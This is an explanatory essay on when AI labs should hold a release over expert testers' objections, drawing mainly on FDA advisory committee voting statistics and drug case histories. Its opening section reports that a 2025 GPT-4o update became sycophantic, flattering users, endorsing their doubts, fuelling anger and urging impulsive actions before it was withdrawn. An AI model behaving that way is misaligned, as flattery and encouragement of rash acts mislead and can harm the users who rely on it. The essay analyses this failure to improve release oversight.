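# When AI release decisions should defer to dissenting expert evaluators

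## What is being decided when a release goes ahead over an objection?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, although some expert testers who had tried it by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it did so because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

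OpenAI had made a release decision, which is the choice to release a model or product, hold it back, or release it with limits. Its automated tests and a trial with real users looked good, but it also faced an objection, which is a judgement by one or more evaluators that a release should not go ahead as planned, whether or not they can measure the problem. Finding a model slightly off is a weak form of objection, since a tester can do so and still favour release, but OpenAI did weigh the remarks as possible grounds for holding the update back. Drug regulators make a similar choice when outside advisers or their own scientists object to a medicine whose trial results look favourable. They have done so for decades, partly in public, and have left a much longer record than AI companies have.

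### What a lab knows before release

An offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees it. Because the old and new versions face the same prompts, developers can compare them directly and repeat the comparison easily. OpenAI uses such tests for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. The scores don't measure behaviour that none of the prompts test. If a lab has no test for flattery, its next model can flatter users far more than the last one did without any score changing.

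Safety evaluations often have a pass mark too, and a model that falls short does not ship. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's blocking tests mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, and it checked whether its most advanced models would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its failures. It measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but mainly to track progress. A pass therefore meant that the model had met OpenAI's standard for the dangers the company had listed, but gave little evidence about whether the model would harm a well-meaning user by agreeing with them.

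An expert tester is a person with relevant skill who tries a model by hand before release and reports what they find. OpenAI's testers are experienced model designers who know its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and the company informally calls their work "vibe checks". A tester can choose the next question based on the last answer, follow up something odd, and notice a kind of fault that nobody has named yet. But a few people holding a few hundred conversations cannot tell whether a fault turns up once in fifty conversations or once in five thousand, and some of what they dislike will be a matter of taste.

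In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old one, and the company compares their reactions. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and how people use the model. This is the only one of the checks that involves ordinary people using the model for their own purposes. But a trial can be too small to catch a rare fault. If a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial that gives the new version to 5,000 people has about a 61% chance of including none of those users (0.9999^5,000). A bigger trial would fix that, but if the company is measuring the wrong thing, such as how much people enjoy flattery, a bigger trial only measures it more precisely.

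Benchmark scores and A/B results are aggregate metrics, which average over many cases. If 60% of users prefer a new version, that figure is the same whether the other 40% found it a little bland or some of them were in a crisis and got dangerous advice. An objection often concerns users like those in crisis, so it can be right without contradicting the metric.

### How the FDA decides on a drug

A company submits an application with its trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a team of agency staff reviews it, including doctors, chemists, statisticians, microbiologists and pharmacologists. Under the federal regulations, in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the agency normally has 180 days to send either an approval letter or a complete response letter, which turns the application down in its present form, though the company can try again.

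FDA's *Step 4*, a guide for patients, gives a simplified account in which the review team makes the decision. The U.S. Code (2020) refers to officials "empowered to approve a drug", such as division directors, and those officials can disagree with the reviewers who report to them.

Before deciding, the FDA may consult one of its 50 advisory committees and panels, which are groups of outside experts whose votes do not bind it. Most members are physicians, statisticians or other scientists, typically joined by a consumer representative and an industry representative, and sometimes by a patient. They meet in public and let members of the public speak, and the agency generally posts the briefing material at least two business days beforehand. A panel brings independence and a range of specialties, but its members usually know the application less well than the people presenting it. The agency's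 staff have spent months with the full application.

Consulting an advisory committee is optional. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the U.S. Code requires the FDA either to refer the drug to a committee before approving it or to summarise in its decision letter why it did not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 55% of the drugs the agency approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with 6% of those it approved in 2021. The FDA (2026) still called the committees a "cornerstone" of its process when it announced a national search for new members in September 2026. The drop in referrals matters to anyone trying to learn from committee votes, because the votes cover only the drugs that the agency chose to refer.

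Some FDA advisory committee meetings end without a vote on what the agency should do. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, counted 409 meetings of human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Members voted on a first approval at 219 of them and took no vote on any regulatory action at 82. The wording of the questions varied a good deal. When a panel voted separately on safety, effectiveness and overall approval, the researchers gave priority to the overall question, and they took the majority answer as the panel's recommendation. After the vote, the Commissioner, who heads the agency, has "sole discretion" over what to do, under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*.

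Replimune's melanoma treatment RP1, now sold as Tudriqev, went through all of these steps. It is a modified virus that doctors inject into tumours. The main trial gave it to 140 patients together with nivolumab, an existing immunotherapy, and had no comparison group. *How RP1 Plus Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to Win Approval in Melanoma* (Doherty, 2026) recounts the three FDA reviews that followed. In July 2025 the FDA turned the application down, largely because the mix of patients made it hard to separate the effect of RP1 from that of nivolumab. It turned down a second application in April 2026. A third went to a panel on 30 July. Replimune reported that tumours had shrunk or disappeared in 33.6% of patients. FDA scientists answered that the standard way of measuring tumours was unreliable for injected tumours, and in one analysis, limited to the 89 patients they considered evaluable, they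 put the rate at 24.7%. *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026) reported that they also argued the company's survival analysis was not "interpretable".

The panel voted 10 to 3 that the results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful", which is just short of recommending approval. A week later the agency approved the drug. It used accelerated approval, a US route that lets a drug onto the market on an indirect sign of benefit (here, shrinking tumours), with trials to confirm the benefit due later. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, puts the results of the confirming trial in late 2027. The FDA (2026) said in its announcement that one in four patients had responded. This was the sceptical scientists' figure, not the company's, so their objection influenced the decision although it did not prevent it.

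### Panel majorities, staff reviewers and outvoted testers

People describe very different events as "ignoring the experts". One is an override, a decision that goes against the majority recommendation of an advisory committee. The best-known recent example is the approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after a nearly unanimous vote against it. But a mismatch between vote and decision needs careful interpretation. Among drugs approved after a negative vote, Daval and colleagues found a median gap of 700 days between vote and approval, long enough for new trial results to arrive. Some of those approvals may have rested on evidence that would have changed the panel's mind too.

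In a different kind of case, a senior official approves a product against the advice of the staff who examined it, and there may be no panel. These reviewers know the data better than anyone else outside the company seeking approval, but they work for the organisation that makes the decision, and nobody has pooled their view with those of a dozen independent reviewers. The RP1 approval comes close to this because agency scientists had publicly argued against the evidence, although an argument at a hearing is weaker than a formal recommendation to refuse.

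A decision-maker can also set aside a minority, as the FDA did with the three panellists who voted no on RP1. A minority objection is weaker evidence by itself than a majority objection. Suppose each of 13 evaluators had a one-in-five chance of objecting to a sound product, independently of the others. Three or more would object to a sound product about half the time, but a majority of seven or more would do so less than one time in a hundred. The one-in-five figure is invented, and real panellists hear the same presentations and influence each other, which makes mistaken majorities more likely than this. The calculation also treats all 13 as equally reliable, so if the three objectors are the only ones who know the relevant subject, it understates the weight of their objection.

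The GPT-4o case is mainly an example of setting aside a minority of testers, because OpenAI says "some" of them had misgivings and describes no vote or majority. It also partly resembles overruling one's own reviewers, since the testers worked for the company that made the decision. It does not resemble an override, so figures on how drugs fared after a panel voted against them apply only loosely to AI releases of this kind. Evidence on dissent among a regulator's own staff is a closer match, but FDA reviewers argue from extensive trial data in an application, while OpenAI's testers were reporting an impression.

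### What "defer" can mean

A lab's decision-maker can defer to an objection in at least four ways.

- Stop the release until the developer changes the product or brings better evidence. A complete response letter does this. It need not be final, as Replimune's two rejections show.
- Delay the release for a named test. Daval and colleagues describe a panel that voted to defer a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until trial results came in; the FDA waited for them and then approved it. Panels also voted to delay two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, and there the agency went ahead before the results arrived.
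- Narrow the release. The FDA approved Tudriqev only in combination with nivolumab, and only for adults with advanced melanoma that surgeons cannot remove and that has progressed despite an earlier immunotherapy of a particular type. For a chatbot the equivalent might be the opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed after withdrawing the update. Narrowing works only if it keeps out the people the objector was worried about, and volunteers for an early version may not be typical users.
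- Answer the objection in writing and release anyway. The duty to explain why a new drug did not go to a panel is a modest version of this.

These responses to an objection take very different amounts of time and effort. A tester who can say only that a model feels wrong may not have given enough reason to delay its release for a month, but the same remark could easily justify two days of extra testing. Almost any objection, however vague, deserves a written reply.

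### When an objection turns out to be right

An objection is proved right when the harm it named occurs, which is a stricter standard than the product failing. In July 2026, an FDA panel of outside experts concluded that Capricor had not proved the benefit of deramiocel, its cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). In November the FDA rejected the therapy and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). The rejection fits the panel's conclusion that the evidence was inadequate, but it does not establish that the therapy doesn't work, because a treatment can work even if the study behind it was unsound.

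One available sign of trouble with a marketed drug is a postmarket safety action, meaning a new warning, safety notice or safety withdrawal after approval. The most serious label change is the addition of a boxed warning, the strongest safety warning on a US drug label. When new safety information calls for a label change, the company has 30 days under the U.S. Code to propose one or explain why none is needed, and the agency can eventually order the change. Safety actions are easy to count because they leave a dated public record, but they match objections only loosely. For example, a panel that opposed a drug because it seemed not to work did not predict a later warning about liver damage. Drugs that nobody opposed also get new warnings, so any count needs those drugs as a comparison.

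The opposite outcome is a false alarm, an objection to a product that turns out to be sound. If the trial due in late 2027 confirms that RP1 helps patients, the FDA scientists' objection will count as a false alarm, even though their criticism of the earlier trial's design may have been correct. Most objections that can be checked are ones that were overruled, because when an objection stops a release, the harm can't occur and often nobody finds out whether the objection was a false alarm.

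Vague objections are hard to score. "Slightly off" is consistent with sycophancy, but also with a dozen other faults, and it is tempting in hindsight to give the testers credit for whichever one appeared. A lab that wants to know how good its testers' judgement is would have to ask them, before release, to write down what they expect to go wrong and how anyone would notice.

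## How often do regulators override their expert panels?

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees. Daval and colleagues compared 298 votes from the 409 drug committee meetings of 2010 to 2021 with the agency's actions through November 2022, and the two matched in 262 cases, or 88%. They excluded a few votes on unusual questions, five ties, eight votes that a later panel on the same drug replaced, and three cases they couldn't classify.

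In 20 of the 36 mismatches, the FDA approved a new drug after the panel had voted against it, and in three more it approved a new use of an existing drug after a vote against. In eight, the panel voted for approval and the FDA did not approve. One of these was volanesorsen, which a panel backed by 12 votes to 8 in 2018. In three cases, the panel wanted a safety measure and the FDA declined to impose it. In the last two, the FDA asked for the withdrawal of two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab that the panel had voted to keep.

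After a panel voted no, the FDA eventually approved 23 of 81 new drugs and new uses, or 28%. An AI lab considering a release over an objection is in the position the FDA was in for those 23 approvals. The 88% agreement figure is a poor guide to how often the FDA overrides an objection, because in 175 of the 262 matches the panel voted yes and the agency approved, so there was no majority objection to override.

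### How long after the vote?

The share of drugs approved after a negative vote depends on when one counts and which drugs one includes. Panels voted against a new drug 66 times. Within a year of the vote, the FDA had approved eight of those drugs, or 12%. By November 2022, it had approved 20 of 60, or 33%. The later count excludes six drugs, including the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, that the FDA approved after a second panel vote went in their favor. Including those six, the FDA approved 26 of the 66 drugs that a panel had once opposed, or 39%.

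The higher figures include late approvals that new trial results may explain. At least 12 of the 20 approvals came more than a year after the vote. The median wait was 700 days, compared with 74 after a yes vote, and the middle half of the waits ranged from 295 to 1,567 days. The FDA usually didn't call the panel back to review any new evidence, so there is usually no record of whether it would have persuaded the members.

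Even when the FDA decides soon after a panel votes, the two may not have considered the same evidence. The FDA approved the cancer drug selinexor within months of a panel's 8 to 5 vote to delay it. By then, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the agency had seen confidential early data from the larger trial that the panel wanted to wait for. The question can also change after the vote. Officials told the aducanumab panel that accelerated approval was not under consideration, but the FDA then used it, as Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare Event* recounts.

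Outsiders can seldom tell these cases apart, because when the FDA approves a drug against a panel's advice, it doesn't usually explain why. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased over the last decade* (Craven, 2022) describes aducanumab as the exception, because the agency's review included a "response and rebuttal" section that addressed the panel's concerns. Without more documents like that, the one-year figure of 12% is probably the best available estimate of how often the FDA approves a new drug against its panel's advice on roughly the same evidence. Because that figure is based on only eight drugs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

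### Why older studies found a stricter FDA

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 panel votes on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. The FDA disagreed with the panel in 22% of cases, and was stricter than the panel in three-quarters of those. According to the breakdown in Brennan (2019), *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, the agency turned down 48 new products that the panel had favoured and approved only eight that the panel had opposed. Daval and colleagues' final count appears to flatly contradict this, with five new products turned down against the panel's advice and 20 approved against it.

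Most of the difference between the two studies disappears when both counts stop at the same point. Zhang and colleagues gave the FDA one year to act. One year after the vote, Daval and colleagues also found the FDA stricter than its panels. It had not approved 22 of the new drugs that panels favoured, and had approved eight that they opposed. That balance reversed only in later years. Similarly, 29 of the 48 products that Zhang and colleagues counted as refusals later won approval.

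A company whose drug is refused can fix the problem and apply again, but an approved drug seldom loses its approval. Approvals therefore accumulate over time after both yes and no votes, even if the agency is perfectly impartial. With a long follow-up, many refusals that went against a yes vote are no longer counted because the drug was later approved, and more approvals are counted as going against a no vote.

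In the long count, the FDA followed 97% of yes votes on new drugs but only 67% of no votes. That gap is absent at one year, when it had followed 85% of yes votes and 88% of no votes. This weakens a well-known argument by Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, who cited the gap in a commentary on the 2023 study and wrote that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs". She may still be right about the agency. *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) reports that she did not think such a leaning was necessarily wrong, if it reflected what the public wanted and not the influence of drug companies.

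The opposite claim, that the FDA is much more cautious than its advisers, is also overstated. The difference in rates is small: in the 2008–2015 votes, the FDA departed from 23% of favourable recommendations and 19% of unfavourable ones, according to MedCity News. The finding is usually presented as three disagreements in which the FDA was stricter for every one in which it was more lenient. But panels vote yes far more often than no, so the agency has more chances to be stricter than they are.

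Three other counts cover the years before and after. *Suboptimum Use of FDA Drug Advisory Committees* (2006), a letter from researchers at the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, is the source of the often-repeated figure that the FDA goes against its panels 28% of the time. It found that the agency went against 20 of 71 votes taken between 2001 and 2004 within a year, though later papers attach the figure to 1997 to 2006. The FDA was no more likely to go against a yes than a no. For 2017 to 2022, 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for panel hearings, counted 133 decisions and found 86% agreement, with 12 refusals after a yes and six approvals after a no. It looked only at the agency's first decision, which again makes the FDA look strict. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*,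 found 85% agreement at 88 drug meetings, allowing a year for the FDA to act. They counted three tied votes as disagreements; excluding those raises the figure to 88%.

In the table, "stricter" means the panel voted yes but the FDA had not approved the product when the researchers checked, and "laxer" means the panel voted no but the FDA had approved it.

| Count | Votes | When checked | Disagreement | FDA stricter | FDA laxer |
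|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | 71 on drugs, 2001–04 | After one year | 28% | Not given | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues, new products | 271 on drugs and devices, 2008–15 | After one year | 21% | 48 | 8 |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs | 215, 2010–21 | After one year | 14% | 22 | 8 |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs | 207, 2010–21 | November 2022 | 12% | 5 | 20 |
| 3D Communications, in Pink Sheet | 133 on drugs and devices, 2017–22 | At first decision | 14% | 12 | 6 |
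| Chaudhry and colleagues | 88 on drugs, 2017–21 | After one year | 15% | Not given | Not given |

I would be cautious about concluding from the table's percentages alone that the agency has become more deferential. Each team chose different products and rules, and the earliest rate is based on only 71 votes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 19% to 40%. Daval and colleagues, who applied one method to all 12 years of their data, found no trend.

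### Warnings and withdrawals

Panels also vote on drugs already on sale, for example on whether to add a warning. In the 2008–2015 data, the FDA departed from its panel in 13 of 27 such cases, and in 12 of those 13 it did less than the panel wanted. Audrey Zhang, the study's lead author, told Brennan that doing less meant failing to put the safety measure in place within a year.

The gap almost disappears with longer follow-up. Daval and colleagues found that by November 2022 the FDA had departed from its panels on only three of 26 safety votes. In those three, the panels wanted tighter limits on steroid injections near the spine, new dosing instructions for acetaminophen (paracetamol), and an end to over-the-counter sales of epinephrine for use in a nebuliser. The two studies cover different years and products, so the comparison is rough, but the most likely explanation is that the FDA often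 does what the panel asked but takes more than a year to do it.

Slowness would also explain why the agency can look strict about approvals and lax about warnings in the same study, since in both cases it had not acted within 12 months. A delayed approval keeps patients from getting a new drug, whereas a delayed warning means they keep taking a drug without being warned. The effect of a lab's delay in handling an objection likewise depends on whether the model is still in testing or already has users.

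### Which drugs reach a panel

The FDA consults expert panels mainly about important new types of medicine or when a decision is especially awkward, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* (2025). Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, told the outlet that the agency often uses panels to help settle disagreements among its own staff. Such drugs probably cause more conflict than routine ones, so a lab that asks expert testers about every model, including minor updates, should not treat the FDA's rates as its own normal level of disagreement.

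Overrides are much rarer as a share of all approvals. In an earlier study, which Craven summarises, Daval and two colleagues counted 482 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. Panels had reviewed 114 of them and voted against ten. About 2% of these drugs therefore reached the market after a no vote, roughly one a year. This is compatible with the 33% above, which is the share of panel-opposed drugs that gained approval. The later count also includes new products made from old ingredients, such as a form of the opioid hydrocodone.

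The same approval can be classified differently depending on the definition used. Flibanserin, a treatment for low sexual desire in women, is on the list of ten drugs approved despite a negative vote. In the 2023 study, it is one of the six drugs that gained a second panel's support, so its approval counts as agreement.

The share of new drugs that went to a panel fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, but the 2010 share was unusually high. *FDA Increasingly Reluctant to Seek Input From External Experts Before Approving New Drugs* (Carome, 2022) gives 59% for 2011 and 8% for 2020. The Public Citizen letter put the share at 40% in 1998 and 52% in 1999, but at only 24% from 2000 to mid-2006, with no year in that period below 15%. Use of panels has gone up and down for decades, but the 2021 share is well below that earlier range.

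Disagreement did not become more common among the cases the FDA still referred to its advisers, as it should have if the agency had simply stopped referring the easy ones. Part of the reason may be that the FDA can avoid disagreeing with its advisers by not consulting them. In 2021 its vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the FDA authorised one without consulting them again, as Daval and colleagues describe. Early in 2022 it authorised boosters for children aged 12 to 15, again without consulting the committee. Marty Makary, then a critic of the agency and later its commissioner, called that "a slap in the face to science". A count that compares each vote with the decision that followed it would miss both authorisations, because neither went against a new vote. These two incidents don't establish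 a rate for vaccine advice.

Whether a decision counts as an override also depends on who sits on the panel. Chaudhry and colleagues found that half of the voters at the 88 meetings were temporary members who joined for a particular session because of their expertise. At seven meetings, most of the permanent members opposed a drug that most of the temporary members supported, and the FDA approved it. With a different mix of members, some of those approvals could have counted as overrides.

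A high rate of agreement doesn't show how much influence the experts had. A drug with a yes vote was about nine times as likely to gain approval at any given point as one with a no vote. Daval and colleagues suggest that panels may persuade the agency, or may correctly guess what it was going to do anyway. They also mention the possibility that the FDA sets up meetings to favour the answer it wants. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of what affects approvals besides trial data. Close agreement between panels and the FDA was the most consistent finding, and it came from independent research teams. But ten of the studies mainly measured how fast the agency decided, which doesn't show whether following the panel led to better decisions.

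### The FDA's committees since 2025

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels that vote on individual drugs. He told KFF Health News that the panels were redundant because the FDA had begun to publish its complete response letters. He also said they took a tremendous amount of work, and that advisers would do better to study general questions, such as which outcomes to measure in trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

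Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, answered that the agency publishes a letter to explain a decision it has already made, but convenes a panel to get advice before deciding. Tidmarsh's argument is also incomplete because the FDA writes these letters when it refuses a drug, so they don't cover the case that matters most here, when the agency approves a drug that experts doubt.

The number of FDA committee meetings had already dropped. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2025), an article in Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills News*, counted 38 meetings across all kinds of committees in 2024 and 11 between January and 6 November 2025, with two more scheduled.

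Makary, who became FDA commissioner in 2025, convened what the agency called "expert panels". *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) draws on an article by Daval and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School to explain how these panels differ from advisory committees. Committee members serve fixed terms. The FDA screens them for conflicts of interest before each meeting, and they discuss its questions together and vote. Panel speakers appear once, give short individual talks and don't vote. The FDA doesn't screen them beforehand or put questions to them as a group. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the US government's audit office, GAO, called for more openness about how the FDA judges committee members' conflicts of interest.

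The first expert panel met in July 2025 to discuss the boxed warnings on hormone treatments for menopause. Makary had wanted the warnings removed, and Diana Zuckerman, the head of the National Center for Health Research, who attended the meeting, said he had filled the panel with people who agreed with him. In November the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warnings, a change Makary described as "based on" the panel. Daval and Kesselheim complain that the agency was seeking advice after it had already decided. Expert panels also make no collective recommendation for the FDA to override.

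It is unclear whether these panels are legal. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires open meetings, advance notice and published documents when an agency seeks advice from an outside group. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the law applies when the agency asks people for advice as a group, not as individuals. Daval and Kesselheim think the FDA designed its panels to avoid the law on that basis and that a court might not accept it. Kanter told Craven that people who follow the FDA generally consider the panels unlawful, but she doubted that anyone had enough to gain from suing.

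Some votes on individual products continued. In July 2026 the FDA's committee on cell and gene therapies considered both RP1 and deramiocel, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* noted. The agency had cancelled a hearing on deramiocel planned for July 2025 and then rejected the therapy without one. After the 2026 votes, it followed the panel on both therapies.

A vote doesn't guarantee independent advice. In July 2026, an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that there was little substantive evidence that the drugs worked or were safe. A few weeks earlier, Perrone (2026) had reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that the panel would include people who promote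 peptides. If the FDA follows such a recommendation, its decision will be counted in the statistics as agreement with expert advice.

The officials behind the turn away from committees have since left their posts. Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner when the FDA began recruiting for committee vacancies in September 2026, and by 1 December Sara Brenner had returned to the job, according to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. The recruitment suggests that the FDA intends to keep its committees, but it doesn't commit the agency to consulting them about any particular drug.

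### A second hearing in Europe

In the European Union, a committee of the European Medicines Agency gives an opinion on each new medicine in the central procedure, and the European Commission makes the final decision. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) covers 47 applications that failed between 2021 and 2025. The committee gave a negative opinion on 16 of them, and the companies withdrew the other 31 before it gave an opinion. Because the study includes only failed applications, it cannot show how often the Commission departs from the committee's advice.

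It does describe re-examination, a step with no regular counterpart at the FDA. A company that receives a negative opinion can ask for one. It has 60 days to set out its grounds, and the committee then has 60 days to reconsider. Twelve of the 16 companies asked for a re-examination. Five withdrew before it was over and seven received a second negative opinion. These figures may understate how often re-examination succeeds, because a study of failed applications would probably leave out companies that won.

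The 2010–2021 data include eight repeat votes on drugs that the FDA sent back to a panel. All eight favoured the drug, including six where the first panel had voted no. The FDA chose which drugs to bring back, presumably ones with a stronger case than before, so the result doesn't show that panels give in when asked twice. But in those six cases, the agency could approve the drug with its advisers' support. An AI lab could do the same with little effort by fixing the fault a tester objected to and asking that tester to try the model again before release.

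## What happened to drugs approved against a panel's advice?

No published study appears to compare later harm in drugs that the FDA approved against a panel's vote with later harm in drugs that panels had endorsed. The best list of overridden drugs comes from *Unwanted Advice?* (2022), the study in which Daval, Ameet Sarpatwari and Aaron Kesselheim counted ten new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2021 after a negative vote. Craven names the ten:

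- roflumilast, for chronic lung disease
- florbetapir, a tracer for brain scans
- omacetaxine, for leukaemia
- olaparib, for ovarian cancer
- panobinostat and selinexor, for the blood cancer multiple myeloma
- flibanserin, for low sexual desire
- eteplirsen, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (a case in which FDA staff also objected)
- oliceridine, an opioid painkiller
- aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease

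Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* reports that panels were worried about safety and effectiveness in six cases. In three others, they doubted that an indirect sign of benefit, such as a change on a scan, would lead to patients living longer or feeling better. These findings cover how often overrides happened and why panels objected, but not how patients fared afterwards.

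### What researchers have measured instead

Daval and Kesselheim (2023), in *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*, reviewed earlier research on FDA panels. Most of it concerns how often the agency agrees with its panels and whether members' financial ties affect their votes. None of the studies they list compares how much harm drugs caused when the FDA followed the panel's vote and when it did not.

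*Does Advisory Committee Transparency Lead to Better Regulatory Decision Making?* (Gaffney, 2013) describes the nearest study, by the political scientist Susan Moffitt. She examined 565 drugs approved between 1986 and 2009, 224 of which had gone to a panel. After adjusting for the drugs' underlying risks, she found that those reviewed by a panel were 2.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning later. This probably reflects which drugs the FDA sends to panels more than the panels' advice. Peter Lurie, the former FDA official, told Relias Media that panels get the "tougher calls", and a statistical adjustment is unlikely to capture everything that makes a case hard.

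Moffitt also found significantly fewer safety alerts for drugs whose panels had no members with a conflict-of-interest waiver, which lets someone take part despite a financial tie. This suggests that the quality of a panel matters, but it isn't evidence of what happens when the FDA ignores a panel's advice.

Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, tried to estimate how often panels are right without waiting for harm to appear. They used transcripts and votes from 2007 to 2020. In their model a product is either good (safe and effective) or bad, and nobody can observe which. Panel members question the company and the FDA's scientists, and each answer shifts their estimate of *p*, the probability that the product is good. A member votes for approval when

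*p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ *e*^*v*,

where *e*^*v* is the value that member places on rejecting a bad product, relative to approving a good one. If a member thinks rejecting a bad product is worth three times as much, *e*^*v* is 3 and they need to be at least 75% sure before voting yes. Two members can therefore agree completely about the evidence and still vote differently.

The estimated chance of a correct recommendation was above 80% for seven of the 15 committees and below 50% for four. Those four were very good at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and poor at the other. Almost all of their shortfall in accuracy came from members' preferences rather than poor information. So a no vote from a committee that turns down most doubtful products is weaker evidence against a drug than the same vote from a committee that usually votes yes. These accuracy figures depend on the model's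 assumptions, because Canen and Iaryczower inferred which products were good from the discussions and votes, without checking against what later happened to patients.

### Six approvals and how they turned out

No direct comparison is available, so the individual cases are the main evidence. The table covers four of the ten drugs on the list and two others, bevacizumab and extended-release hydrocodone. Bevacizumab was already on sale for other cancers when the FDA approved it for breast cancer in 2008, before the study period began. Extended-release hydrocodone is a new product made from an old ingredient.

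| Drug and year of approval | Vote (for–against) | Main objection | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer, 2008 | 4–5 | It slowed the cancer but had not lengthened lives, and it had serious side effects | New trials found no survival gain, and the FDA revoked this use in 2011 | Benefit never confirmed |
| Extended-release hydrocodone, 2013 | 2–11, one abstention | Risk of addiction and misuse | The maker introduced a version designed to be harder to abuse in 2015 | Unclear |
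| Olaparib for ovarian cancer, 2014 | 2–11 | The evidence came from part of a mid-sized trial, and a larger one was under way | The larger trial succeeded, but the FDA had first approved a different use, which the maker later withdrew | Benefit later confirmed for the use the panel considered |
| Panobinostat for multiple myeloma, 2015 | 2–5 | Severe side effects for a modest delay in the disease | The required further trials never took place, and the FDA withdrew approval in 2022 | Benefit never confirmed |
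| Selinexor for multiple myeloma, 2019 | 5–8 | Severe side effects, and a trial without a comparison group | A randomised trial succeeded, and the FDA widened the approval in 2020 | Benefit later confirmed |
| Aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease, 2021 | 0–10, one uncertain | One of two near-identical trials had failed | The maker abandoned the drug in 2024 before finishing the trial meant to confirm its benefit | Benefit never confirmed |

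None of the six clearly belongs in a further category, harm that the panel had named. Most of these panels objected to weak evidence of benefit or to side effects already seen in the trials, rather than predicting a new danger.

Bevacizumab is the clearest case in which later evidence supported a panel's advice. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* recounts that some experts welcomed the approval because they thought it was "a matter of time before a survival benefit is documented". Two more trials then found no difference in overall survival and a smaller delay in the cancer's growth than the original trial had found. None of the trials showed a better quality of life, and all showed more serious side effects, including severe bleeding and holes in the gut. With this evidence, the panel, which had opposed the approval by only one vote, voted 12 to 1 in July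 2010 to remove the use.

Aducanumab is harder to interpret. The FDA asked its panel whether it was reasonable to treat one favourable trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked, although an identically designed trial had failed, and nobody said yes. After approval, many doctors wouldn't prescribe the drug, Medicare would pay for it only within clinical trials, and the maker gave up before anyone learned whether it helped. *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, from Emory's Goizueta Business School, therefore goes too far when it concludes that hindsight makes it easy to see that the FDA was wrong. Two related antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed patients' decline modestly in large trials. Their results lend some support to the FDA's argument that clearing amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, could help patients, but they don't show that the FDA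 read aducanumab's own trials correctly.

Panobinostat also left the market with the panel's worries unresolved. Its main trial found that it delayed the disease's progression by about four months, and the FDA responded to the panel's worries by approving it for a smaller group of patients who had already tried other treatments. The company that later bought the drug gave up the approval because it could not feasibly run the further trials the FDA had required.

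FDA's *Withdrawn CDER Product-Specific Guidances* (2026), a list of withdrawn advice to generic drug makers, records that approval ended for both panobinostat and olaparib capsules. Neither entry includes a finding that the drug left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons. AstraZeneca had replaced olaparib capsules with tablets, which are still on sale. A count of withdrawn approvals would therefore include both drugs, although only panobinostat stopped being available as a treatment.

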